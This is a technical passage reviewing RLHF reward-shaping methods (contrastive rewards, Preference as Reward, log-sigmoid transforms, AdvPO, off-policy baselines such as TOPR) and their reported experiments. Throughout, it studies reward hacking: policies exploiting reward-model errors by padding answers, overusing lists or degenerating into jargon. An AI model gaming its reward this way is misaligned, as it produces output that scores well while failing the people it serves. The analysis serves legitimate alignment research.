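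The gain was more impressive on RED-EVAL, a test that uses prompts designed to get harmful answers out of a model. The average success rate of the attacks was 4.3% with contrastive rewards, 11.6% with PPO, 16.1% with DPO and 47.2% for the starting model. Most of the improvement over PPO came from one of the three attack templates, chain of utterances, where the success rate fell from 23.9% to 10.1%. Shen and colleagues write that their model had the lowest rate on every template, but DPO's was half a percentage point lower on the other two. They don't report how often each model refused harmless requests, so part of the gain could come from refusing more often in general.

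### More baseline responses, and harder prompts

Shen and colleagues repeated the training with one, three and five baseline responses per prompt. The first three result columns show the new model's lead over PPO in the human-assisted evaluation, in points, and the last three show how often UltraRM preferred the new model to PPO.

| Baseline responses | Harmlessness | Helpfulness | Summaries | UltraRM, HH-RLHF | UltraRM, summaries | UltraRM, PKU |
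|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.7 | 2.9 | 3.0 | 49.2% | 74.0% | 51.4% |
| 3 | 11.7 | 14.7 | 15.0 | 52.4% | 81.0% | 51.4% |
| 5 | 17.7 | 18.5 | 28.0 | 54.4% | 80.0% | 51.8% |

The paper concludes that more baseline responses give better results. The results for helpfulness and summaries support this, but those for harmlessness show no steady trend. UltraRM's average score was highest with three responses on all three datasets. The lead on helpfulness rose from 2.9 to 18.5 points, but this rise is uncertain because the difference between two such leads has a standard error of about 12 points if their errors are independent.

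The paper also reports gains of 3 and 15 points on summaries with one and three baseline responses, but the printed percentages show more losses than wins. Read in the order that fits the other rows, they give 42% wins and 45% losses with one response, and 34% wins and 49% losses with three. Either the wins and losses are in the wrong order, or the method did worse than PPO until it had five baseline responses. UltraRM's results make the first explanation more likely, but its win rate for summaries with five responses is 80.0% here and 74.0% in the main results.

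Shen and colleagues then split the prompts by how well the SFT model's responses had scored. Training raised the reward more on the low-scoring prompts, so they conclude that contrastive rewards help most on difficult prompts. Ordinary PPO might show the same pattern, since those prompts leave more room for improvement, but they don't report this breakdown for PPO.

Chance could also produce part of the pattern if the stored averages were used as the "before" scores. Some prompts end up in the low group because their five sampled responses happened to be poor. If scores on each prompt have a standard deviation of 1, and the prompts' true averages are normally distributed with the same standard deviation, then even without training, new responses would score about 0.15 higher than the stored averages in the low half and about 0.15 lower in the high half.

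### What else could explain the gains?

Besides changing the baseline, the method stopped dividing rewards by a running standard deviation and added the factor λ. Shen and colleagues say that removing the division improved results by itself, but they don't say whether the PPO models in the comparison kept it. If those models kept it, some or all of the gain could come from its removal.

Training PPO with and without the subtraction, at the same fixed reward scale, would separate the two effects. A replication would also need the correct PPO settings. The paper gives a discount factor of 0.95, which would shrink the reward for a 100-token response to 0.6% of its value at the first token. The discount factor was probably 1, and 0.95 was probably the value of the parameter printed next to it.

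The paper does not report how far the policies moved from the reference policy. Because λ can weaken the KL penalty, ordinary PPO with a lower KL coefficient β might have done as well. Plotting quality against KL divergence would test this. Reporting response lengths would also help, because GPT-4 and reward models can rate longer answers higher.

The claim that the method makes training robust to reward errors is the least tested. The experiments never add known errors to the reward to see whether contrastive rewards reduce the damage. They also use UltraRM and PairRM to evaluate only the finished models and don't track a gold reward during training, so they can't show whether the method delays the point at which real quality starts to fall.

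### Later comparisons

The paper is still a preprint. Shen and colleagues posted it in March 2024 and last revised it two days later. The closest later test is in *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024), which shares three authors with the earlier paper. Its main method, AdvPO, trains against the most pessimistic reward within the reward model's estimated range of error. One comparison method, PPO-ref, is ordinary PPO with the reward of reference responses subtracted. These responses can be good ones from the dataset instead of samples from the SFT model, so PPO-ref is similar to contrastive rewards but not necessarily the same.

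PPO-ref and PPO were not compared directly, but AdvPO was compared with both. On summaries, AdvPO led PPO by 57 points and PPO-ref by only 16, which suggests that subtracting the reference reward helped. The 41-point difference is more than three times its standard error. On HH-RLHF, AdvPO led PPO by 11.0 points and PPO-ref by 10.5 (the paper prints 10.0), which shows no sign of a benefit. Shen and colleagues' strongest result was also on summaries, but the AdvPO work comes from an overlapping team and also rescales the rewards by λ.

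The same work includes the kind of test that still needs to be run on contrastive rewards. The researchers labelled the training pairs with a 13-billion-parameter gold model, flipped 30% of the labels at random, and tracked the gold reward throughout training. PPO's gold reward rose and then fell, while AdvPO largely avoided the decline. The test didn't include PPO-ref.

*Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (Fu, Zhao et al., 2025) describes the contrastive-reward formula but does not test the method. Its experiments use subtraction only inside functions that limit the size of the reward, where subtraction also changes how strongly the function compresses each score. *CPGD* (2025) tests the effect of subtracting a baseline separately, and results on maths benchmarks fell significantly when the group average was not subtracted from the rewards. However, that average comes from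 the current policy's responses, and it replaces the baseline that the critic estimates in PPO.

*PVPO* (Feng, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) uses the plain subtraction on tasks with checkable answers. It samples 5 or 16 responses per prompt from the initial model and subtracts their average reward from each new response's reward, with no critic. This gives a training signal even when every new response to a prompt fails. If the stored average is 0.4, each failure gets −0.4, whereas GRPO would give them all 0. PVPO resamples the baseline every 500 updates, much like the second round that Shen and colleagues proposed.

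Feng and colleagues report better results than earlier methods on nine datasets, using Qwen models with 7 and 14 billion parameters. Their method also drops prompts that the initial model always solves and adds correct solutions from a 72-billion-parameter model for some prompts that the initial model never solves. The overall results therefore don't show how much the baseline contributed. They also provide little evidence about reward models trained on human preferences, or about adding a stored average to PPO, which already has a critic. None of these later studies isolates that change.

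Some newer methods adjust the stored scores as the policy improves. *BASIS* starts from the average reward that the KL-penalised optimal policy would earn at a given β, which it can estimate from stored responses. If a share $q$ of the reference policy's answers are correct, that average is

$$V_\beta = \frac{q\,e^{1/\beta}}{q\,e^{1/\beta} + 1 - q}$$

With $q = 0.2$, the estimate is 23% at β = 5, 65% at β = 0.5 and 97% at β = 0.2. At each update, *BASIS* picks the β that best fits the latest rewards and combines the estimates with rewards from other prompts in the batch. The chosen β generally fell during training, which suggests that the unadjusted average predicted the policy's rewards less accurately as training went on. On a maths model partway through training, the combined estimate had a mean squared error 69% lower than a single average for the whole batch.

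*Accelerating RL for LLM Reasoning with Optimal Advantage Regression* (2025) instead starts by estimating the optimal policy's value from stored responses, so training needs neither a critic nor a group of responses.

Both methods were designed for reasoning tasks, and the adjustment in *BASIS* could be sensitive to errors in a learned reward. For the question about red wine, the five stored scores averaged 2.0 and the highest was 2.5. At β = 0.1, the adjusted average would be 2.47, so a single overrated response could almost determine the baseline.

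## Does limiting the size of the comparison protect better against reward hacking?

With plain subtraction, raising a response's lead over the baseline from 7 points to 8 adds as much reward as raising it from 0 to 1. Several methods instead pass the lead through a curve that flattens out, so increasing an already large lead adds little reward. In tests on small models, this often kept PPO from collapsing, but it did little to improve the best model that training reached.

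### Why large leads deserve less trust

The statistical survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* explains that optimisation can concentrate on responses where the reward model's error is large and positive, which makes very high scores suspect. Whether flattening helps depends on how the errors are distributed. With the independent, normally distributed noise described earlier, a higher score always means higher expected quality, so flattening only discards information. Suppose instead that true leads follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and that the reward model measures them correctly except for one response in 1,000, to which it adds 8 points. A measured lead of 3 is then almost certainly real, because a mistaken response would need a true lead of −5 to reach it. A measured lead of 8 is almost certainly a mistake, and the true lead averages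 about 0.

The table shows what three responses would earn under plain subtraction and under two curves, the sigmoid σ and its logarithm.

| Lead over the baseline | Plain subtraction | Sigmoid | Log-sigmoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.73 | −0.313 |
| 3 | 3 | 0.95 | −0.049 |
| 8 | 8 | 0.9997 | −0.0003 |

At β = 0.1, the optimal policy under plain subtraction multiplies the odds of the third response against the second by about $5 \times 10^{21}$. With either curve, the factor is 1.6. If the reference policy gives the third response once for every 10,000 times it gives the second, the optimal policy under either curve still gives it less than twice for every 10,000 times it gives the second.

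Unlike subtracting a baseline alone, applying a curve to the difference changes the gaps between responses' rewards by an amount that depends on the baseline. The choice of baseline therefore affects the optimal policy.

The protection has limits. Both curves always rise, so the mistaken response still gets a slightly higher reward than the good one, and a small β magnifies that difference. At β = 0.005, the sigmoid's gap of 0.047 multiplies the odds of the mistaken response over the good one by about 12,000. Errors close to the baseline also remain. In the earlier example of two equally good answers about red wine, padding raised the lead from 0 to 1. The sigmoid gives the short answer a reward of 0.50 and the padded one 0.73, so at β = 0.1 the optimal policy multiplies the odds of the padded answer over the short one by about 10.

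Plain subtraction gave a factor of 22,000, but most of the sigmoid's improvement on that comes from making the reward smaller. The sigmoid's slope is never more than 1/4, so near the baseline it acts much like plain subtraction with β four times as large. To show that the sigmoid's shape also helps, an experiment has to compare policies at the same KL divergence or try several values of β.

### Deriving the log-sigmoid

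Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, derived the log-sigmoid from a definition of what training should achieve. Let $G = 1$ mean that a response is good. Their target is the reference policy's own distribution of responses, restricted to the good ones. By Bayes' rule, this is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,P(G=1 \mid x,y)$. They add an exponent to control how strongly training favours good responses:

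$$\pi_{\text{target}}(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,P(G=1 \mid x,y)^{1/\beta}$$

By the formula for the KL-penalised optimum, training on a reward $u$ leads to this target if $u = \log P(G=1 \mid x,y)$.

A reward model trained on comparisons doesn't give this probability for a single response. People only compare responses to the same prompt, so their choices show the differences between rewards but leave an arbitrary offset in each prompt's scores. Applying a curve to these scores would make the optimal policy depend on the offset, because the offset would determine which part of the curve each prompt's scores fall on.

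Wang and colleagues therefore call a response good if a person would prefer it to a chosen reference response. The Bradley-Terry model gives the probability of that directly, and the reward becomes

$$u(x,y) = \log \sigma\big(r(x,y) - r(x,y_{\text{ref}})\big)$$

The offset cancels inside the brackets. A rescaling factor like λ is also unnecessary because the size of a difference already has a meaning. A difference of 1 means the higher-scoring response has a 73% chance of winning the comparison.

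In their example, one response would beat the reference 99% of the time and another 99.9%. At β = 1, training on raw rewards multiplies the probability of the second relative to the first by about 10, though a person would hardly notice the difference between the two responses if the reference was already good. With the log-sigmoid, the factor is 1.01.

Wang and colleagues used PPO to train a small version of Google's PaLM 2, with 220-million-parameter reward models trained on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons. For helpfulness, the reference value was the estimated 85th percentile of the SFT model's scores on each prompt. For harmlessness, it was the score of a stock refusal such as "I can't answer that". They trained with many strengths of the KL penalty to compare policies that had moved equally far from the SFT model. The transformed reward gave higher win rates than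 the raw one at every distance, measured with both a larger reward model and a prompted PaLM 2 model.

The policies also less often formatted answers as lists or told people to consult a professional, both of which the reward models scored too highly. At similar KL divergence, the transformed reward produced fewer very high and very low scores. The larger reward model may have shared some of the small ones' errors because it was trained on the same comparisons, but the PaLM 2 judge was not trained on them.

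The derivation also gives a way to combine goals. If judgements of helpfulness and harmlessness are independent, adding the two log-sigmoids gives the log-probability that a response is good in both respects. For example, a response that beats the reference 90% of the time on each goal has the same total raw reward as one that beats it 45% of the time on one goal and 99% on the other. The transformed sum favours the balanced response by a factor of 1.8 at β = 1.

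Wang and colleagues then tested the subtraction and the log-sigmoid separately on the helpfulness task. Subtracting the reference value alone performed the same as using raw rewards, and applying the log-sigmoid alone performed worse. This is one of the few direct tests of subtraction in PPO, although the reference value was a high percentile rather than the average that Shen and colleagues used. The lack of benefit from subtraction matches what theory predicts for an ordinary baseline when a critic is already present.

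### Preference as Reward

Fu and colleagues use the sigmoid itself. Their method, Preference as Reward (PAR), samples $M$ responses from the reference policy and sets the reward to

$$r_{\text{PAR}}(x,y) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} \sigma\big(r(x,y) - r(x,y_{\text{ref}}^m)\big)$$

Each term is the reward model's estimate of the chance that a person would prefer the new response to one reference response, so the average is an estimated win rate against the reference policy. For the red wine question, the five SFT responses scored between 1.4 and 2.5. A new response that scores 2.5 gets 0.62, and one that scores 10 gets 0.9996. The contrastive reward would be 0.5 for the first and 8 for the second.

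Fu and colleagues argue that large rewards also disturb the critic, which has to predict them, and their plots show a steadier critic loss with PAR. To explain this, they prove a limit on the variance of the return, the discounted sum of rewards still to come. If every token's reward lies between −1 and 1 and the discount factor is γ, then

$$\mathrm{Var}[G_t] \le \frac{1}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

At the paper's setting of γ = 0.999, this limit is 1,000,000, which is far too loose to be useful, and it assumes that the KL penalty on each token stays small. A simpler argument gives a more useful limit. Apart from the KL penalty, PAR gives each response a single reward between 0 and 1, so the variance of that reward can't exceed 0.25, whereas raw rewards have no such limit.

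The main experiment trained Gemma2-2B with PPO on about 33,000 examples from UltraFeedback. PAR used ten reference rewards per prompt. The table shows length-controlled win rates against the SFT model on AlpacaEval after one pass through the data, as judged by DeepSeek-V3.

| Reward | Win rate against SFT |
|---|---|
| Unshaped | 0.1% |
| Log-sigmoid | 47.6% |
| WARM | 60.7% |
| Min-max | 67.0% |
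| PAR | 70.8% |

WARM averages the weights of several reward models, five in this experiment. Min-max rescales each score using the lowest and highest scores seen so far in training.

A win rate of 0.1% means that the unshaped run had collapsed, which makes it a weak baseline. Its responses included strings of meaningless aerospace jargon. The KL coefficient of 0.005 probably contributed to the collapse. In the 2025 version of the paper, raising the coefficient from 0.01 to 0.1 improved the win rate of unshaped training.

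The min-max result also suggests that scale accounts for much of the difference. Min-max rescales scores linearly, without a baseline for each prompt. For a given range of scores, it has the same optimal policy as the raw reward with a larger KL coefficient. If scores span 20 points, a coefficient of 0.005 with min-max is equivalent to 0.1 with the raw reward. This rescaling alone came within 3.8 points of PAR's win rate. With AlpacaEval's 805 prompts, each win rate has a standard error of about 1.6 points.

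Two other results are better evidence for the curve. PAR had a higher win rate than unshaped training with the coefficient of 0.1, although their proxy rewards were similar. When Fu and colleagues trained for a second pass, the win rates of min-max and WARM fell while PAR's stayed high.

They also compared the reward model's estimated win rate with the win rate based on DeepSeek-V3's verdicts. The two agreed until the estimate reached about 0.8, after which the DeepSeek-V3 win rate dropped. An estimate of 0.8 corresponds to a reward lead of only 1.4 points, where the sigmoid is still fairly steep and a policy can gain up to another 0.2 by increasing its lead. PAR slows the policy down in this unreliable range but doesn't stop it from entering.

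### Does PAR need both the baseline and the curve?

Fu and colleagues applied the sigmoid to the raw score, without a baseline. This did much worse than PAR with a single reference response. Adding more references to PAR made little difference, so a rough baseline seems to be enough, and developers can avoid most of the extra sampling.

In the 2025 version, Fu and colleagues also tested subtracting the baseline without applying the sigmoid, which is a contrastive reward without the factor λ. They report significantly worse performance and conclude that centring alone is not enough. The 2026 revision includes the formula but not this test. Wang and colleagues' ablation also found no benefit from subtraction alone, though neither experiment included Shen and colleagues' rescaling.

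The two teams' results differ more on the log-sigmoid. Wang and colleagues compared it only with raw rewards, which it beat in both teams' experiments. But in Fu and colleagues' experiment it produced a model slightly worse than the SFT model, which is hard to reconcile with Wang and colleagues' results.

The KL penalty is one likely reason. Suppose scores on a prompt have a standard deviation of 1. An average SFT response then scores about 1 point below the 85th percentile, and the log-sigmoid's slope at that score is 0.74. PAR's slope at the start of training is at most 0.25. With the same KL coefficient, the log-sigmoid's slope is about three times as large relative to the penalty. Wang and colleagues varied the penalty and compared policies at equal KL divergence, which removes this difference.

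The log-sigmoid also has no lower limit. A response 8 points below the reference earns about −8, so bad responses can produce large negative rewards, and Fu and colleagues blame large rewards for disturbing the critic. But the log-sigmoid keeps rewarding improvement on prompts where the policy does badly. Moving from 8 points below the reference to 3 points below raises the reward by 4.95 with the log-sigmoid and only 0.047 with the sigmoid.

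Errors in the reference value could also matter. Wang and colleagues trained a predictor on 64 responses per prompt. An estimate of the 85th percentile is typically off by 0.4 standard deviations with ten responses, PAR's default number, and by 0.16 with 64. PAR's success with one reference makes this explanation less likely, although the log-sigmoid may be more sensitive to such errors. The published comparisons are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

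### Four base models, and a smaller effect with GRPO

The 2026 revision added tests on the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF, with GPT-5-nano as the judge. The table shows how the win rate against the SFT model changed during training.

| Base model | PPO, unshaped | PPO with PAR | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-2B | Declined after about 10,000 steps | Rose steadily | Stable with or without PAR |
| Gemma2-9B | Fell to zero | Stable | Slight late decline with or without PAR |
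| Llama3.1-8B | Collapsed | Stayed above 60% | Fell from 68% to 52% unshaped; ended near 62% with PAR |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | Rose gradually | Rose gradually | Ended at 84% unshaped and 81% with PAR |

PAR prevented serious failures in PPO on three of the four models. The fourth, Qwen3-4B-Base, never collapsed, even without PAR. Fu and colleagues suggest that its earlier training on reasoning made it less sensitive to the shape of the reward, but they did not test this.

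The effect may be smaller with GRPO because it divides each group's rewards by their standard deviation, which largely reverses the flattening. If three responses in a group have leads of 6, 7 and 8, the sigmoid shrinks the differences between them to less than 0.003. After the division, their advantages are −1.37, 0.36 and 1.00, about as far apart as the −1.22, 0 and 1.22 that GRPO computes from the raw scores. Fu and colleagues' PPO also normalises advantages, but over a whole batch, so a prompt with flattened rewards still affects the update less than other prompts do. Dividing by the group's standard deviation also limits the advantages in unshaped GRPO, which makes it less exposed to extreme scores.

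Fu and colleagues acknowledge that PAR has a limited effect on the win rate of a run's best checkpoint. Its main advantage is that the win rate stays high for longer, so stopping at exactly the right moment matters less. A developer who can measure real quality throughout training could stop an unshaped run near its peak and get a similar model. PAR helps more when the developer sees only the proxy reward, which keeps rising after quality starts to fall.

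DPO on the stored preference pairs reached a win rate of about 74% on Llama3.1-8B, well above GRPO with PAR. To check the judge, GPT-5-nano, two of the researchers rated 200 responses from a PAR run on Gemma2-2B without relying on its verdicts. They put the policy's win rate at 70.0% and 71.5%, close to the judge's 68.5%, but they did not rate an unshaped run for comparison.

### Choosing a reference response

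The baseline matters when the reward passes through a curve, so developers have to decide how good the reference response should be. Xu, Zuo and colleagues (2025) tested this at ByteDance in *A Unified Pairwise Framework for RLHF*. Their reward model takes the new response and a fixed reference response together and estimates the probability that the new one is better. PPO then maximises that probability. They chose the reference by sampling $n$ responses from the SFT model and keeping the one that an ordinary reward model scored highest.

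The trained model's overall score on an internal benchmark rose from 39.2 with one sample to 40.7 with the best of 5 and 41.7 with the best of 30, then fell to 41.2 with the best of 50. Xu and colleagues attribute the decline to reward-model errors among the highest scores. Choosing the worst of five gave 40.1, better than a single random sample, which they attribute to its more consistent quality. A random sample is good on some prompts and poor on others, so the same win probability represents different levels of quality. The differences are small, and they report no repeated runs.

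On a 70-billion-parameter model, the method raised the overall score from 50.9 with PPO to 52.3. It gained 4.0 points on the reasoning test KOR-Bench and 3.0 on the science questions of GPQA, but lost 1.5 on LiveCodeBench. Xu and colleagues credit much of the gain in reasoning to reduced reward hacking. But their new reward model was also more accurate than the ordinary one on two of three test sets, so the result doesn't show how much of the improvement came from limiting the reward.

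### Discounting a lead by its uncertainty

A sigmoid treats every lead of 8 with the same suspicion, even when the data support it well. AdvPO, the method that the previous section compared with PPO, discounts a lead according to how uncertain it is. Zhang, Ton and colleagues, in *Mitigating Reward Overoptimization via Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, start from the reward model's last layer, which turns a response into a list of features $e(x,y)$ and multiplies them by learned weights $\hat\phi$. The preference data leave a range of plausible weights around $\hat\phi$. AdvPO trains the policy to do well against reference responses under the least favourable weights in that range:

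$$\max_{\pi}\;\min_{\phi}\;\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[r_\phi(x,y_{\text{ref}})\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

The inner minimum has an exact solution. Let $g$ be the average features of the policy's responses minus those of the reference responses. The worst-case lead is then

$$g^\top\hat\phi - b\sqrt{g^\top M^{-1} g}$$

where $M$ summarises the features in the preference data and $b$ sets how cautious the method is. The square root is small when the data cover the features in which the policy differs from the references.

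Suppose the data determine the weight of usefulness to within 0.1 and the weight of length only to within 1. One policy leads the references by 1 point because its answers are one unit more useful. The uncertainty in that lead is 0.1, so its worst-case lead is 0.9. Another policy leads by 1 point because its answers are two units longer and each extra unit adds half a point. The uncertainty in that lead is 2, so its worst-case lead is −1. PAR would give both policies about the same reward.

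The subtraction has a greater effect here than in a contrastive reward, because AdvPO subtracts before it chooses the worst case. A feature that the policy's responses share with the references, such as being about carpets, cancels from $g$ and adds no uncertainty. Without references, the method would penalise the policy for uncertainty about the reward's absolute level, which comparisons can't determine.

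The measure of uncertainty is imperfect because Zhang and colleagues build $M$ from individual responses rather than from the differences within each pair. A feature that both responses in a pair always share therefore counts as well covered, even though comparing them gives no information about its weight. Subtracting the references limits the harm because most such features cancel.

AdvPO is also less pessimistic than methods that penalise each response for its own uncertainty. It uses one set of weights for all responses, so errors that would favour some responses and penalise others can partly cancel.

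Zhang and colleagues tested the effect of the reference responses by removing them from AdvPO. On summaries, full AdvPO led the version without references by 57 points, with a 95% margin of error of 15. On the HH-RLHF dialogue dataset, it led by 6 points, with a margin of 11. They attribute the difference to the quality of the references, which was high for summaries and uneven for dialogue. On summaries, references did not help another cautious method, an ensemble of three reward models, which trailed AdvPO by 57 points with or without them.

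The evidence that the worst-case calculation improves on plain subtraction is weaker. AdvPO's leads over PPO-ref, given in the previous section, are both smaller than their 95% margins of 19 points on summaries and 11 on HH-RLHF. In the separate test with a gold reward model, *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* reports that the estimated uncertainty generally rose as the gap between proxy and gold rewards grew. That test used a KL penalty of zero to provoke reward hacking, so it shows that the uncertainty estimate works as a warning signal under severe conditions, but not how much it adds to a well-chosen penalty.

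## What does a baseline do when the responses come from an older policy or a fixed dataset?

In on-policy training, subtracting a baseline changes how noisy the updates are but not their average. When the responses come from an older policy or a fixed dataset, the baseline also affects which policy training produces. A low baseline keeps the policy close to the data, while a high one can concentrate it on a single response, even if the reward model scored that response too highly. Importance weights for whole responses would cancel this effect, but they vary too much to be practical for long texts, so several recent methods adjust the baseline instead.

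### Why the baseline no longer cancels

Let μ be the policy that wrote the responses and π the policy in training. Without importance weights, subtracting a baseline $b$ adds this term to the average update:

$$-b\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\mu}\big[\nabla\log\pi(y \mid x)\big] = b\,\nabla\,\mathrm{KL}(\mu\,\|\,\pi)$$

If μ and π are the same, the term is zero. Otherwise, a positive baseline pushes π away from μ, the policy that generated the data, and a negative baseline pulls π toward μ. Le Roux, Bellemare and colleagues (2025) prove this as part of a more general result in *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE*.

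Suppose each response has its own logit, an adjustable parameter that sets its probability. The baseline pushes the logit of response $y$ by $b\,(\pi(y)-\mu(y))$. For example, if a response makes up 33% of the data and the policy gives it 50% of the time, a baseline of 0.25 pushes its logit up by about 0.04, whatever its reward, and a baseline of −0.5 pushes it down by about 0.08. A positive baseline therefore reinforces changes that training has already made. If training begins from μ, the baseline has no effect at the start, and its effect grows as the policy moves away from μ.

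Prompt offsets also become more serious. If the reward model scores all carpet advice 3 points too high, training on stored carpet advice has the same effect as lowering the baseline by 3. In on-policy training, the same offset would only add noise.

### Three responses and three baselines

Arnal, Narozniak and colleagues (2025), in *Asymmetric REINFORCE for off-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, study the simplest version of this problem. They train on responses from μ with the update

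$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\mu}\big[(r(y)-V)\,\nabla\log\pi(y)\big]$$

where $V$ is a baseline that the developer chooses. There are no importance weights and no KL penalty.

Suppose a fixed dataset contains three responses equally often, with rewards of 1, 0.5 and 0. Their average reward $\bar r_\mu$ is 0.5. Write $a(y) = \mu(y)\,(r(y)-V)$ for the push that each response gets from the data. Its logit then changes at a rate proportional to

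$$a(y) - (\bar r_\mu - V)\,\pi(y)$$

With $V=-0.5$, the pushes are 0.50, 0.33 and 0.17. Because $\bar r_\mu - V$ is 1, the logits stop changing when the probabilities equal the pushes, so the policy settles at those values.

With $V=0.25$, the worst response has a negative push, so its logit keeps falling and its probability goes to zero. The other two settle where their logits change at the same rate, which requires a gap of 0.67 between their probabilities. The final probabilities are 0.83, 0.17 and 0. With $V=0.4$, the gap would have to be 1.67, which is impossible, so the top response ends up with all the probability.

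The general formula that Arnal and colleagues prove for baselines below the data's average gives the same three results:

$$\pi(y) = \frac{\max\big(0,\;a(y)-\tau\big)}{\bar r_\mu - V}$$

Here τ is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. In the example it is 0, 0.042 and 0.1.

The last two columns of the table show the average quality of the policy's responses, first if all three scores are right, then if the top score is a mistake and that response is really worth 0.

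| Baseline | Probabilities | Quality if the scores are right | Quality if the top score is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.17 |
| −0.5 | 0.50, 0.33, 0.17 | 0.67 | 0.17 |
| 0.25 | 0.83, 0.17, 0 | 0.92 | 0.08 |
| 0.4 | 1, 0, 0 | 1.00 | 0 |

Raising the baseline increases both the benefit from correct scores and the harm from a mistaken one. With the lowest baseline, the probability of the overrated response still rises from 33% to 50%, but there is no net harm here because the policy gives the worst response less often. On-policy training without a KL penalty would eventually put all the probability on the top-scoring response with any of these baselines. Choosing a low baseline is therefore a way to be cautious when training on stored responses, but not when training on-policy. A KL penalty can serve a similar purpose in both cases.

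### What happens at the data's average reward

As the baseline rises towards the data's average reward, fewer responses keep any probability. When it reaches the average, $\bar r_\mu - V$ is zero and the logits keep changing without slowing down. The response whose logit is pushed up most ends up with all the probability, unless there is a tie. The size of the push depends on how common a response is in the data as well as on its reward, so the response that remains may not be the one with the highest reward.

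This happened in the small example by Yao and colleagues, where the policy converged to a common second-best response. With a baseline of 0 instead of the average, the best response, which made up 10% of the data, would end up with 17% of the probability. Repeating the procedure on fresh data from each new policy would raise its share to about 61% after ten rounds.

When the baseline is above the average reward, the outcome of training can depend on the starting policy. In the example with rewards of 1, 0.5 and 0, if the baseline is 0.9 and the policy already gives the worst response 95% of the time, training would make it always give that response. A policy that starts as a copy of the data policy would not fail this way, but a policy that has changed a lot and then trains on old data again could.

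Arnal and colleagues prove that if the baseline is below the average reward of the policy that generated the data, the new policy's expected reward is at least as high as that average. Over repeated rounds, only a sufficiently low baseline guarantees that the policy reaches the best response, but a very low one slows progress. They checked this in a simulation with 100 possible responses, each with a random reward between 0 and 1. The data policy's average reward was 0.54. In a single round, rewards tended to rise as the baseline approached this average. The trained policy still used many responses when the baseline was below the average, but only one when the baseline reached it. Over 40 rounds, baselines of 0.5 or less led to better final policies than 0.525 or 0.54, and policies trained with a baseline at or above the average stopped improving after the first round.

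The researchers then trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on competition maths, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one. An older copy of the model wrote eight solutions per problem, and they refreshed the copy every 250 updates. The baseline was the average reward of the eight solutions plus a constant. Setting it separately for each problem matters because a single baseline for all problems would be above the average reward on hard problems and below it on easy ones.

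With negative constants, training accuracy tended to improve as the constant approached zero, and test accuracy improved less clearly. With constants of zero or above, accuracy on both sets collapsed, and larger constants made it collapse sooner. All seven repeated runs with a constant of zero collapsed, but lowering the baseline by 0.1 kept training stable. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct gave similar results. Arnal and colleagues attribute the collapse to a loss of variety. In the simulation, settling on one good response can still earn a fairly high reward, but a language model needs varied behaviour to solve many different problems.

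GRPO also subtracts the group's average reward, so on old responses its baseline is at the threshold for collapse. Clipping may explain why it usually doesn't collapse. That would fit Yao and colleagues' earlier finding that a similar algorithm collapsed on old responses once they removed its clipping.

### Fading out the bad responses

A low baseline avoids the collapse by giving less weight to bad responses. Le Roux and colleagues wanted to learn from them as well. They trace the instability to ordinary off-policy updates, which never stop lowering the logit of a bad response. On-policy training rarely samples a response once it has become unlikely, but a fixed dataset contains it as often as before, so the updates continue and can eventually damage the model's other behaviour.

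Their algorithm, TOPR, treats rewards above and below zero differently:

$$\text{update} = \begin{cases} r(y)\,\nabla\log\pi(y) & \text{if } r(y)\ge 0\\[4pt] \min\!\Big(\dfrac{\pi(y)}{\mu(y)},\,1\Big)\,r(y)\,\nabla\log\pi(y) & \text{if } r(y)<0\end{cases}$$

A good response always gets full weight, as in supervised fine-tuning. A bad response gets less weight as the policy becomes less likely to produce it. If its probability has fallen to a hundredth of what it was under μ, it gets a hundredth of the original weight.

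The main experiment trained Llama 3 8B on school maths for one pass without a KL penalty, using 16 solutions per problem that the model had written before training. Plain REINFORCE improved at first and then collapsed, and most of its final outputs had no readable answer. PPO stopped improving because most responses soon moved outside its clipping range. DPO did better, and TOPR did best. Training on correct solutions alone was stable but gave substantially lower accuracy than TOPR, so the wrong solutions were useful.

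Full, uncapped importance weights worked as well as TOPR in the default setup. When the researchers used a dataset with 60% wrong solutions and loosened a separate limit on gradient size, TOPR still improved on the starting model, but with full weights the share of bad outputs rose from 12% before training to 31%.

In TOPR the baseline $c$ mainly changes the balance between good and bad responses. With rewards of 1 and −1, and a share $p$ of correct solutions in the data, the effective share becomes

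$$\tilde p = \frac{p\,(1-c)}{1+(1-2p)\,c}$$

Accuracy was highest when the effective share was about 10–20%, on both school and competition maths. If half of the stored solutions are correct, this corresponds to a baseline between 0.6 and 0.8. A baseline equal to the average reward always gives an effective share of 50%, so the best results came from baselines well above the average, where Arnal and colleagues saw training collapse. The two results are compatible because TOPR gives almost no weight to bad responses that the policy no longer produces, and without this such a high baseline would risk collapse.

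It is less clear how to use TOPR with a reward model, whose zero point is arbitrary. If the three example responses keep their scores of 1, 0.5 and 0, none is negative and TOPR reduces to weighted imitation, with resulting probabilities of 0.67, 0.33 and 0. Subtracting 0.5 from each score first gives the top response a probability of 1. Le Roux and colleagues tested only rewards for correct and incorrect answers, where the zero point is obvious.

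### Putting the KL penalty inside the reward

With a KL penalty, there is a baseline that works whoever wrote the responses. It follows from the formula for the optimal policy, which rearranges to

$$r(x,y) - \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} = V^*_\beta(x), \qquad V^*_\beta(x) = \beta\log\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}\big]$$

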